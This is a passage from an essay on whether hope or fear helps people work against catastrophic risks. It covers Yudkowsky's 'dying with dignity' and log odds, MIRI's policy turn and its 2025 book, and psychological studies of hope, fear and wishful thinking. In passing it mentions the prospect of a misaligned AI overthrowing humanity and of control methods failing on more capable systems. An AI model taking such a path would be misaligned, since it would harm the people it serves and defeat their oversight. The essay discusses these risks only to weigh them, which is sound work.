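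Ladish accepted that last worry but thought a shortage of good plans was the bigger problem. The better phrase therefore depends on the listener. People inclined to fool themselves need Yudkowsky's warning more, and people close to giving up need Ladish's encouragement. Speaking personally, Ladish was sure only that "dying with dignity" was the wrong phrase, and doubted that "playing to your outs" would suit everyone.

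### Counting in log odds

The odds of survival are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it does not. The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives the log odds in bits, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance raises the odds from 1/99 to 1/49, which adds about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds from 1 to 51/49, which adds only about 0.06 bits.

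| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in probability | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1 percentage point | 1.01 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 1:1 to 51:49 | 1 percentage point | 0.06 bits |
| 98% to 99% | 49:1 to 99:1 | 1 percentage point | 1.01 bits |

With eight billion people at risk, each of these changes would save 80 million lives on average, but the first adds nearly eighteen times as much dignity as the second. The unit is therefore encouraging for someone who thinks the chance is 1%, because she can see a large number instead of a negligible one.

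Log odds also divide credit fairly among projects that multiply the odds of survival. Seven projects that each double the odds would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to about 56%. The first would add one percentage point and the last about 17, but the last would have added only one point if it had come first. Counting each doubling as one bit gives every project equal credit, whatever the order. Yudkowsky warned readers not to expect such a rise, since he thought a handful of projects would add a few bits, more bad news would arrive, and everyone would die.

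The unit is misleading when people compare efforts that start from different odds. Imagine two islands with equal populations, and a donor who can raise one island's chance of survival from 1% to 2% or the other's from 50% to 56%. Helping the first island adds 1.01 bits and helping the second adds only 0.35, but the donor would save six times as many lives on average by helping the second.

Averaging dignity over the possible results of a gamble is also a mistake. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival. A careful plan would certainly raise it to 12%, while a risky plan is equally likely to raise it to 30% or cut it to 1%. The risky plan is better for survival because it gives an overall chance of 15.5%, but it loses about 0.76 bits of dignity on average, while the careful plan gains 0.30. When survival is already likely, averaging bits can instead favor too much risk. It would rank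 an even gamble between 99% and 70% above a guaranteed 88%, even though the gamble gives an overall chance of only 84.5%.

People can avoid this second error by averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result into bits. Log odds always rise with probability, so the risky plan's 15.5% then beats the careful plan's 12% on either measure. To compare work on preventing extinction with other good causes, they need to go back to probabilities and lives. Dignity can help a person notice that a small improvement is worth having, but not decide how much of her life to devote to it.

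### From dignity to a public campaign

MIRI had spent most of its effort on technical research and on reaching people who might do it. By 2023, its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but they also saw the public and officials taking warnings of extinction more seriously than they had expected. MIRI therefore put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders still thought this was very unlikely to work, but every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to, so someone trying to raise humanity's log odds of survival would have made the same choice.

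In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A comment in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity as something MIRI had never tried before. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) notes that the "if" in the title is deliberate. The last part of the book, which ends with a chapter titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope", is more hopeful and gives the Cold War and the thinning of the ozone layer as examples of dangers people have already dealt with.

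Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind mostly because the book addresses a different question. In 2022, he despaired of making superhuman AI safe. In the book, he and Soares hope that people will not build it. They write that "the situation is not hopeless" because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. Someone can consistently believe that making such a machine safe is almost impossible and that not building it is merely very difficult.

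Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, describes how money, ambition and the fear of missing out drive companies forward, and finds the final chapter too optimistic. The two precedents don't remove this doubt. Governments avoided nuclear war while keeping their nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky and Soares need governments never to build superintelligence. Governments did phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but manufacturers could sell substitutes. An AI company that gave up superintelligence might have nothing as valuable to sell.

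The legal and security publication Lawfare raises the opposite possibility, that the danger is smaller than the book claims. It considers the book's central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend, whether an AI that doesn't do so would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. If the answers are favourable, humanity's odds were never as low as Yudkowsky thought, and people have less need of an attitude suited to near-certain defeat. But simply assuming the most comforting answer to each question would be the mistake he warned against in 2022.

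## Does hope lead people to act?

Pettit thinks hope keeps people working when the odds would otherwise discourage them. Anders thought it makes them leave the work to others, and van der Lugt expects pessimists to keep going longer than optimists. These claims are partly psychological, and psychologists have tested some of them. Most of their evidence concerns climate change, and most of the people they studied were students or members of the public rather than people who work on such dangers for a living.

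### What a hopeful answer can mean

Suppose a survey asks Ana how hopeful she is about the danger she works on, and she answers "very hopeful". She may only mean that she feels good when she pictures a safe future. She may believe that her work on safeguards makes a difference, which psychologists call efficacy. Or she may believe that other people are already solving the problem. Researchers have counted all of these as hope, but they give her different reasons to go to work, and with the last belief she could reasonably stay at home.

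Efficacy has two parts. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that she can carry out an action, and response efficacy is her belief that the action would help. Someone may be sure she can write to a politician and still doubt her letter would change anything.

Surveys that ask people how hopeful they are also don't separate hope from optimism, so research on "hope" is partly research on optimism. Such a survey would put Ana, who gives safety a 10% chance, in the same group as Clara, who gives it 60%.

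### What hopeful people do

The fullest summary of the evidence is *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement included eating less meat, joining a campaign, supporting climate policies and wanting to learn more. In the 39 studies that measured people's hope, its average correlation with engagement was 0.18, which means that differences in hope account for about 3% of the differences in engagement. The correlation varied a great deal with what people were hopeful about.

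| What people were hopeful about | Number of studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A message they had just seen | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change not being serious, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

People who felt hopeful about taking action were the most engaged. That is close to saying that people who think action works are the most likely to act, so this kind of hope may be largely a sense of efficacy. People who were hopeful because they saw no need for action were less engaged. In 2012, Maria Ojala had already separated "constructive" hope from hope that comes from denying the problem, according to NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, a summary for environmental educators.

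Researchers disagree about whether hopeful feelings are less strongly linked to engagement than hopeful thinking. The review *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2023) concludes that hopeful thinking is consistently associated with engagement, while the results for hopeful feelings are mixed. Geiger and colleagues found little difference, with average correlations of 0.14 for thinking and 0.18 for feeling. Both averages combine very different hopes, so it is probably more useful to ask what a person is hopeful about than whether the hope is a feeling or a way of thinking.

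Some kinds of doubt also go with a willingness to act. In December 2013, researchers surveyed 1,310 American adults, leaving out those who were sure that global warming was not happening. They measured two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt, and asked people how likely they were to take political action, such as signing a petition or writing to an official. These intentions correlated positively with believing that humanity would rise to the occasion (0.19) and with doubting that most people would change their ways (0.14). They correlated negatively with trusting nature or technology to fix the problem (−0.43) and with believing that people could do nothing about it (−0.43).

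The survey fits van der Lugt's distinction between pessimism and fatalism. People who thought others were doing too little were slightly more willing to act, while people who thought nothing could help were much less willing. The hopeful belief was also more strongly correlated with political intentions among people who thought others were doing too little. Someone who thinks people can solve a problem, but may well not try, has a good reason to act.

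These correlations do not show that hope makes people act. All 22 of the purely correlational studies in the meta-analysis surveyed people only once, so they cannot establish whether hope or action came first. Action may produce hope. When interviewers asked people at a climate march what gave them hope, some said they had none until they arrived and saw how many others had come. A sense of efficacy might also produce both, since someone who learns that her city council reads letters from residents may become more hopeful and also write one.

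### Trying to make people hopeful

Experiments can separate these explanations, because researchers decide at random who sees a hopeful message. Geiger and colleagues found 24 experimental studies that tested 33 ways of raising hope, mostly short messages. On average, these raised engagement by 0.08 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw a hopeful message would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52% of the time.

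The most common kind of message told people that society could deal with climate change, for example by describing new policies or solar panels. In twelve tests, these messages had an average effect of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Messages about what the reader could do had a larger average effect, 0.18, in two tests, but this could also be due to chance. Neither figure supports Anders's fear that hope makes people passive, but the results suggest that a speech about how much humanity can achieve is unlikely to get many people to act.

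The messages may have done little because they raised hope by an average of only 0.31 standard deviations. If hope affects action as strongly as the correlations suggest, engagement should rise by 0.31 times 0.18, or about 0.06, close to the 0.08 that Geiger and colleagues found. On this reading, hope does lead people to act, but researchers need better ways to produce it.

However, if hope leads people to act, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. They seemed to at first, but the relationship disappeared without one study that had very large increases in both. Geiger and colleagues also point to experiments in which the correlation between hope and engagement vanished or became negative once researchers took efficacy into account. The social psychologist who led those experiments says in the University of Groningen's *Martijn van Zomeren* (2019) that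 "hope didn't help." It made people feel a little better, but it did not make them more willing to demonstrate, sign petitions or take shorter showers.

Efficacy is the more likely explanation, but controlling for it could hide some of hope's effect. Pettit thinks hope stops people from losing heart. If it does so by making them more confident that they can act, then comparing only people with the same confidence removes the effect he describes. To settle this, researchers would need to measure hope first, efficacy later and action last.

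### Training instead of messages

Two longer programmes had a much larger average effect (0.49) than the messages. One trained environmental educators, and the other had people take part in a simulation of world climate negotiations. Neither had a control group. The researchers compared participants before and after the programme, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

The training programme is still informative because the researchers measured both parts of hope in Snyder's theory. Before the training, 114 educators at places such as zoos and aquariums rated how often they discussed climate change with visitors, on a scale from 0 (never) to 8 (every day). Their average rose from 2.86 to 4.19 at least six months later. The increase was larger among educators who had become better at seeing ways to start these conversations, but not clearly larger among those who had only become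 more determined. This supports Hu's view that people need practical work to attach their hopes to, and suggests that many of these educators already had the will but lacked a method.

Some newer studies also use longer programmes. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, gave 31 university students in the Netherlands a six-week course and compared them with 27 others. The students recorded their climate-related behaviour for two weeks before the course, two weeks after it, and another two weeks three months later. The researchers report increases in advocacy, activism and civic participation. But the course aimed to change twelve psychological factors at once, so the study cannot show how much hope contributed. A simple comparison of groups this small would also miss an effect below about 0.5 standard deviations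 more often than not.

Other people may matter as much as lessons. *With a little help from my friends*, a follow-up to the meta-analysis, notes that short messages may be a poor way to build hope about taking action and looks at social support instead. That fits both what the marchers said about the crowd and Pettit's view of hope in groups.

### When good news weakens motivation

Someone who believes that others are already solving a problem has less reason to help. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested this using the news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014, for the first time in forty years. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of progress in cutting emissions. People who read the optimistic account felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were less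 motivated to help reduce emissions. The optimistic account also didn't make people feel more able to make a difference, which Hornsey and Fielding had thought it might.

This is the best evidence for Anders's complaint, but it is too narrow to fully support it. People learned that emissions had stopped growing, but not what they could do next. The gap in motivation between the two groups could have come from good news making people complacent, bad news motivating them, or both. The meta-analysis has a similar problem. Three messages promising that people could keep the environment as it was seemed to lower engagement by 0.19, but researchers had compared them with warnings about severe harm.

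A campaigner who reports progress should also say what is left to do. If nine of ten laboratories have replaced their faulty seals, residents who hear only that the problem is nearly over have a reason to relax. The campaigner could also tell them which laboratory has not replaced its seals and when its managers will hold a public meeting that residents can attend.

### Imagining disaster

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), the largest experiment on climate messages, tested eleven approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature. A "doom and gloom" message, meant to frighten people about the consequences of climate change, raised their willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But among people who doubted climate change, the message appeared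 to reduce support for climate policies.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also gave participants the option of a harder task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they finished paid for a real tree, up to eight trees. None of the eleven approaches increased tree planting, and four reduced it, including the doom message. Such a message can therefore make people more willing to share a warning but less willing to do tedious work to address the danger.

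The experiment is much better evidence that willingness to share differs from willingness to work than it is about despair. The researchers suggest that doom may have made planting a few trees seem futile. But the approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may simply have run out of patience, although adjusting for time removed only some of the negative effects. More than half of the control group also finished all eight pages, which left the other groups little room to do better.

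Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found more support for fear as a motivator. They tested 17 exercises against a control group in a study of 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change. The exercise that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine themselves living through a bad future that people could have prevented. It also made them angrier and more afraid. Imagining a good future that came from climate action did not reliably increase intentions, whether people pictured themselves or a fictional character in it.

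Jonas would have welcomed this result, which counts against the idea that people must imagine a good future before they will work for it. But in two other experiments, people who imagined a utopian society became more hopeful, and the more hopeful people were more willing to take collective action. In the second experiment, imagining a dystopia had a similar indirect effect through fear. These indirect effects do not by themselves show that imagining a utopia made people more willing to act overall.

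Sinclair and colleagues also found that making a detailed plan increased people's intentions to act, as did writing a letter to a child who would read it in 2050. The letter made people angrier, more hopeful and more determined at the same time, so people can feel hope and fear together. Neither calculating people's carbon footprints nor telling them which actions cut emissions most increased their intentions, even though both persuaded people that those actions had a larger impact.

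This is compatible with the evidence for efficacy, because participants were asked how much an action would help if *many people* did it. Someone may believe that emissions would fall if millions of people stopped flying, and still think that her own flight makes no difference. The two exercises that most increased people's confidence in their own ability to act did increase their intentions. The belief that an action would work if everyone did it may be one of the least motivating beliefs that researchers group together as efficacy.

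These results all concern what people said they would do. Participants could click through to sign real petitions, but a programming error lost some of the records. Effects on intentions are not always larger than effects on behaviour. In the meta-analysis, attempts to raise hope had an average effect of 0.19 on directly measured behaviour and 0.05 on intentions, although the difference could be chance. It is safest to treat intentions and behaviour as separate results.

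### Why fear needs something to do

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for much longer, and they still disagree about whether such messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American public health agency favours using fear, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks it does not work. According to *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded from a comprehensive 2015 meta-analysis that frightening messages work, but other researchers have found that they can make people defensive, especially people who feel unable to follow the advice.

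Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model explains why. Suppose residents learn that a dangerous virus has escaped from a laboratory in their town. They first judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If they think it isn't serious or couldn't affect them, they ignore the warning. If they are frightened, they ask whether anything would protect them and whether they could do it. If the warning says that a clinic at the library will vaccinate everyone on Saturday, they can reduce the danger by going. If it offers no way to protect themselves, they can reduce only their fear, perhaps by deciding that the newspapers are exaggerating or no longer reading them.

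This would explain how Thunberg's call for panic could move an executive to act but paralyse someone with no power. In one experiment from Geiger and colleagues' meta-analysis, Armbruster, Manchanda and Vo (2022) gave Canadian students messages that differed in whether they stressed losses or gains and whether they said that action could work. The message that stressed losses and said that action could work increased support for climate policy most. The message that stressed gains and said that action could work made students more hopeful but persuaded them less.

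Fear may also work better for single actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions people have to repeat, according to research cited in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. But the same paper describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study, on tetanus, measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

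Reducing a catastrophic risk usually takes years of repeated work. Fear could get someone to attend a first meeting but be a poor reason to keep attending for years.

### Whether pessimists last longer

Van der Lugt's claim is about that fortieth meeting, and the climate studies provide very little evidence about it. Geiger and colleagues found only one study of committed activists. It surveyed members of Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement, just once, so it could not show who would still be protesting two years later. Only three of the 46 studies measured engagement at a later time.

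Pessimists do sometimes act. Some people interviewed at the climate march said they had no hope and were marching out of duty. This shows that the kind of activist van der Lugt describes exists, but interviews at a march miss the pessimists who stayed at home and the optimists who left the movement after its last defeat.

There is better evidence that appeals to duty can work without promises of success. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, people who received moral arguments for climate action recorded civic and political actions at a rate 34% higher than the control group. Many of these actions were small, such as looking up information or talking to a friend. People who received the arguments recorded at least one action on an average of 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group. The experiment was longer than most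 of its kind, but much shorter than a political campaign. The arguments may also have made some people more hopeful, so the result does not show that appeals to duty work without hope.

### From climate change to other dangers

People can reduce emissions a little by flying less, eating less meat or paying for renewable energy, but changing what they consume doesn't reduce the number of nuclear weapons. For nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI, an ordinary person's options are mostly political, such as voting, protesting, donating or writing to a representative.

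The meta-analysis gives some reason to think the general findings carry over to political action. Hope correlated at 0.19 with public actions, such as campaigning, and at 0.21 with private ones. Hopeful messages had nearly the same small effect on both. The weak link between hope and action therefore does not seem limited to cases where people can buy something or give something up.

The findings about efficacy are harder to transfer. They suggest telling people what they can do and that it will help, but for some dangers this would be false. If a campaign told someone that her letter would probably prevent a nuclear war, it might get her to write by turning her into another Clara. It could honestly tell her that officials count letters, or that a treaty needs two more votes. Campaigners may have to find small steps with visible effects, and be honest that the final outcome remains very uncertain.

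Specialists can act more directly. A laboratory manager can replace a worn seal, an AI engineer can refuse to approve a system that failed its tests, and a diplomat can draft an inspection clause. The training for educators may be a better guide to how specialists would behave than the short messages, because it taught people to act within their own jobs. But talking to visitors at an aquarium is easier than challenging an employer, and none of the studies in the meta-analysis focused on politicians or business leaders.

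One direct test of AI messages suggests that extinction is a poor theme for mobilizing the public. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and two partner organizations, describes the test, which had 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The authors think this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily relate extinction to their own lives. That would fit Sinclair and colleagues' result, in which people imagined a disaster happening to *themselves*.

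However, the test compared different topics rather than hopeful and frightening versions of the same message. A message about losing one's job can be as frightening as one about extinction. The Centre for Future Generations argues that concern about everyday harms would create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks. That depends on which laws people demand, since compensating workers who lose their jobs would do little to prevent extinction.

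Doubt about a danger could also change how people respond to warnings about it. Participants in the 63-country experiment rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average, but the doom message seemed to backfire among those with low belief. If many people find extinction from AI hard to believe, frightening them about it might backfire too, though this is a guess based on findings about climate change.

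### A study that could settle the question

A better study would start with people who have already volunteered to work on a danger, since Pettit and van der Lugt both discuss people who want to help. Researchers could recruit volunteers from campaigns on climate change, AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, along with some professionals, and give everyone working on the same danger the same honest forecast. They would then ask each person to estimate the odds herself and to say how hopeful she felt, whether she thought her work helped, and whether she thought others were already solving the problem.

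The researchers would randomly assign people to one of two courses of equal length, or to a control group that would spend the same time on something unrelated. One course would train people to keep the chance of success in mind, as Ana does, and the other to keep the possible harm in mind, as Jonas recommends. Half the people in each course would also plan specific tasks. Keeping the courses the same length would avoid the problem of tired participants in the tree-planting experiment, and having only half the people plan would let the researchers see whether hope adds anything to knowing what to do.

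For at least two years, the campaigns would record attendance, hours of work and donations, so that researchers didn't have to rely on what people said they would do. Most campaigns would suffer some defeat in that time, and the records would show who came back afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.08, the study would need about 2,450 people in each group, compared with about 66 for an effect of 0.49.

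If people trained in hope did more than the control group while giving the same odds, that would support Pettit and Calhoun. If only the planning groups did more, hope would look like a by-product of efficacy. Researchers could also test whether people who began as pessimists stay involved longer after a defeat than equally committed optimists. But they could not assign people to be pessimists, so something else about the pessimists might explain the difference.

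## Does hope distort judgement of risk?

Wanting safety raised Clara's credence in it from 10% to 60%. Schopenhauer thought that hope regularly does this to people, and Bovens thought that it at least makes it harder to stick to the evidence. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1950s, mostly by giving people a reason to want some outcome and seeing whether they then think it more likely.

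Surveys alone can't establish whether hope distorts judgement of risk. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, warn against concluding that the voters' wishes produced their predictions. Someone who has heard good things about a candidate may both like him and expect him to win, and some voters come to prefer whoever seems to be ahead. To test whether wishes affect predictions, researchers have to change what people want without changing the evidence.

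### Predictions and probabilities

In a 1951 experiment, children learned what share of each pack were picture cards before drawing from it. When the share was one in ten, almost half expected to draw a picture card if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The difference was much smaller among undergraduates who later did the same task, as 61% expected a picture card when it would win them a point and 48% when it would lose them one.

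Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, asked people for probabilities instead of predictions. They showed people a two-coloured grid, or a jar of beads in two colours, and asked how likely a random draw was to produce one of the colours. People's estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them some. In other experiments, people read about rivals, such as parents fighting for custody of a child. Readers did not think a rival more likely to win when that rival was made more deserving, though promising readers a prize if one side won had a slight effect. In the last experiment, people who stood to gain from a large weekly move in the Dow Jones share index did not think a large move more likely than did people who stood to gain from a small one.

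Krizan and Windschitl's meta-analysis also found that wanting an outcome affected people's predictions more than their probability estimates. Across 12 samples of people playing games of chance, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26, which would raise the share of people predicting it from 50% to about 69%. But in nine samples where people estimated the probability of an outcome, wanting it made almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations), and half of the individual effects were in the pessimistic direction. In five samples with more natural subjects than cards and beads, the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations).

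The split probably arises because a prediction forces people to choose. If half the cards are pictures, the evidence favours neither answer, so people may as well name the one they would like. Someone who predicts that a treaty will hold may therefore give it the same odds as a colleague who predicts that it won't.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that wishes can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how likely people think an outcome is once they have the evidence in front of them. They and a colleague tested for wishful thinking again during the 2002 and 2006 football World Cups. People promised money if a particular team won its next match gave that team a better chance than people promised money if its opponent won. But the researchers found about the same difference when they offered no money and just told people that one of the teams was of special interest.

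That result should worry Ana more than Clara. On Chignell's theory, Ana has hope because her mind keeps returning to the one chance in ten. If singling out an outcome is enough to make it seem more likely, her hope could slowly raise her credence even if her wishes have no effect on it. Ben's credence would slowly fall, because he dwells on the other nine chances.

### When the bad outcome is frightening

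*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that gave people a stronger reason to deceive themselves than beads in a jar do. In the first, 60 people had to say whether patterns tilted left or right. If a pattern tilted one way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock in the next eight seconds. Their answer did not affect the shock, and they could earn money by getting it right. They correctly identified 72.3% of the patterns that carried no risk of a shock and 68.6% of those that did.

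Three more experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money. Across all four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. In one of the money experiments, the gap was about 17 percentage points. The gap was wider when the patterns were harder to read. Paying up to 200 times more for correct answers did not shrink it in the first three experiments. In the fourth, people could improve their accuracy by counting coloured dots, and higher pay reduced wishful thinking among some of those who counted.

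These are the best demonstrations so far that people misread evidence because the truth would be unpleasant, but the size of the effect needs careful interpretation. The last three of the four experiments asked people to choose an answer, and earlier researchers had also found the most bias in tasks of this kind. The shock experiment measured credence as well. On average, people put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%, which is 1.4 points below the true rate of 50%, whereas Clara's credence moved by 50 points.

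In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues presented the same kind of payment as either a possible loss or a possible gain. People again showed wishful thinking about losses, but they were somewhat pessimistic about gains. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory studies found so little wishful thinking because nearly all of them used gains. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bar-Hillel and Budescu compared gains with losses and still found no wishful thinking.

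If fear of a shock makes people misread the pattern, then fear, like hope, can lead people to believe they are safe. A laboratory manager who dreads an outbreak has a motive to read an ambiguous pressure test as a pass. Jonas wanted people to cultivate fear so that they would see distant dangers clearly, but these experiments suggest that fear could sometimes have the opposite effect. They also suggest that a remedy is to check again, for example by repeating the pressure test, since people who counted the dots were less able to fool themselves.

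### Good news and bad news

People might become too optimistic if they took good news more seriously than bad, even if they judged each piece of evidence fairly well. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, they showed the person the average risk for similar people, and later they asked all the questions again. In their example, someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40% and learns that the average is 30% lowers her estimate to 31%. Someone who says 10% and learns the same average raises her estimate only to 14%.

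Fifteen of the 19 participants adjusted their estimates more after good news than after bad, although they remembered both equally well. On average, participants changed their estimates about twice as much per point of error when the news was good. If people respond this way to reports about pathogens or AI, encouraging and alarming reports that should cancel out would leave them more confident than before.

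Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, replied that the method would produce this pattern even in people with no bias, and showed this by simulating unbiased people. One problem is that a person's own risk can differ from the average. A lifelong non-smoker may put her risk of lung cancer at 1% while knowing that the average is 6%. If researchers tell her the average and she keeps her estimate, they record her as ignoring bad news, even though she has learned nothing new. Another problem is that most misfortunes are rare. If an event has a rate of 10%, people can underestimate it by at most ten percentage points but overestimate it by up to ninety.

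According to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, the objection implies that people should look pessimistic when the same method is applied to rare good events, and Shah and colleagues reported this result. Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the critics' experiments had confounds of their own. After correcting for these, they found optimism about good events too. They also said the simulations relied on assumptions that did not match how real participants behave.

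Later work has mostly favoured the critics. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compares how people change their beliefs with what probability theory requires, and finds a widespread tendency to change them too little, called "conservatism". In 2022, Burton and colleagues found lopsided updating for life events that were neither good nor bad, which wishful thinking could hardly explain. People may still favour good news in some settings, but this method is a poor way to show it.

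### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

Some kinds of optimism do more good than others. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting to succeed, which is a judgement, from daydreaming pleasantly about success. In 1991, she and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 women in a weight-loss programme. After a year, the women who had expected to succeed had lost about 12 kilograms more than those who had not, but the women with the most positive daydreams about their new figures had lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative ones.

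Oettingen and Doris Mayer found something similar among graduates looking for work. Two years later, those who had often enjoyed fantasies about a good job had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less, while those who had expected to find one had done better. Oettingen thinks expectations are informative because they usually rest on past performance, whereas fantasies let people enjoy success before they have worked for it. In later experiments, people told to fantasize also felt less energetic, so the link probably doesn't just reflect differences in the kind of people who daydream.

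This complicates Calhoun's example of the hopeful engineer, who goes to work feeling that the island will be full of people in twenty years. The feeling might motivate her to work, or it might be so pleasant that she doesn't. This might also explain why imagining a good climate future did not reliably increase people's intentions to act.

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person pictures the goal and then the main obstacle to it. An engineer might imagine the pathogen treaty in force and then imagine a government refusing to admit inspectors, which gives her a specific problem to work on. She has to picture the goal first so that she sees the obstacle as standing in its way. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) pooled 21 studies in which people combined the exercise with a specific plan for dealing with the obstacle, and found an average improvement in goal attainment of about 0.34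 standard deviations.

In Oettingen's experiments, the exercise made people with good prospects more committed and people with poor prospects less so, while those who only fantasized were about as committed whatever their chances. Matching commitment to prospects guards against wishful thinking, but it can discourage worthwhile work when success is unlikely. If the island's engineers contrasted its survival with everything in the way, they might give up, although their work is worth doing. They would do better to use the exercise on a goal within reach, such as finishing next year's section of the sea wall, and to calculate separately whether the whole project is worthwhile.

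### Whether fear does better

Fear can affect how people judge dangers other than the one they are afraid of. In 1983, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a newspaper-style report of one person's death and then asked them how many people die each year from various causes. The readers raised their estimates even for causes unrelated to the story. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which Gerd Gigerenzer estimates led to about 1,500 additional road deaths. Some people also habitually expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment. Engelmann and colleagues found some sign that these people were less prone to wishful thinking, which fits the idea that the two habits bias judgement in opposite directions.

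In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James answered W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that a person who refuses to believe because she might be wrong has also let an emotion decide for her, the fear of error. He saw no proof that being duped by hope is so much worse than being duped by fear.

Clara's shelter shows when he is right. By turning it down, she gave up $4 million on average. Suppose another colleague, Eva, is so afraid of a different disaster that she gives it a 60% chance when the evidence supports 10%. She builds a shelter on the same terms, paying $5 million to prevent $10 million of losses if the disaster happens. On average it prevents only $1 million of losses, so she is also $4 million worse off, having overestimated her risk by as much as Clara underestimated hers.

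But suppose each shelter would prevent $100 million of losses. Eva is then right to build hers even at the true figure of 10%. An unnecessary shelter wastes at most the $5 million it costs, while someone who refuses a necessary one out of hope could lose as much as a net $95 million. For catastrophes, then, too much hope usually does more harm than too much fear. The exception is when the precaution is itself dangerous, as when those travellers drove instead of flying.

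### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

James also argued that people sometimes need to believe something before it can become true. His example is a train full of passengers who let a few robbers loot it. Each passenger is brave enough to fight but expects to be shot before anyone joins in. If each believed that the others would fight back, they all would, and nobody would try to rob the train. Either expectation would come true if all the passengers held it, so the evidence can't settle which one is right, and the passengers may as well adopt the hopeful one.

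Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only studies in which people had no control over the outcome, because optimism isn't necessarily biased when people can affect what happens. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to think that wanting to win improves her chances. We can therefore learn very little from those studies about a diplomat's optimism about her own treaty, which she can influence.

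Even when believing in success makes it more likely, the effect is seldom large enough to make the belief accurate. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of success if governments are certain it will fail and a 30% chance if they are certain it will succeed, and that the chance rises evenly in between. The chance is then 10% plus a fifth of the probability that governments assign to success. If they all assign 60%, they raise the chance to 22% but still overestimate it by 38 percentage points. Their estimate would be accurate only if it were 12.5%.

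Belief does not change a physical or technical fact. Nobody can make a virus less infectious by expecting it to be. An engineer's confidence in a filter may lead her to improve it, but it does not affect whether the filter she has already installed works. Nor does confidence affect whether a method for controlling an AI system will keep working on a more capable one. James accepted this, and wrote that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". Most hopes about catastrophe combine claims that belief can help make true with claims that it cannot. "We will get through this" depends partly on whether governments cooperate and partly on whether the safeguards work. Confidence may help with cooperation, but it can only mislead people about the safeguards.

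### Sceptics of doom

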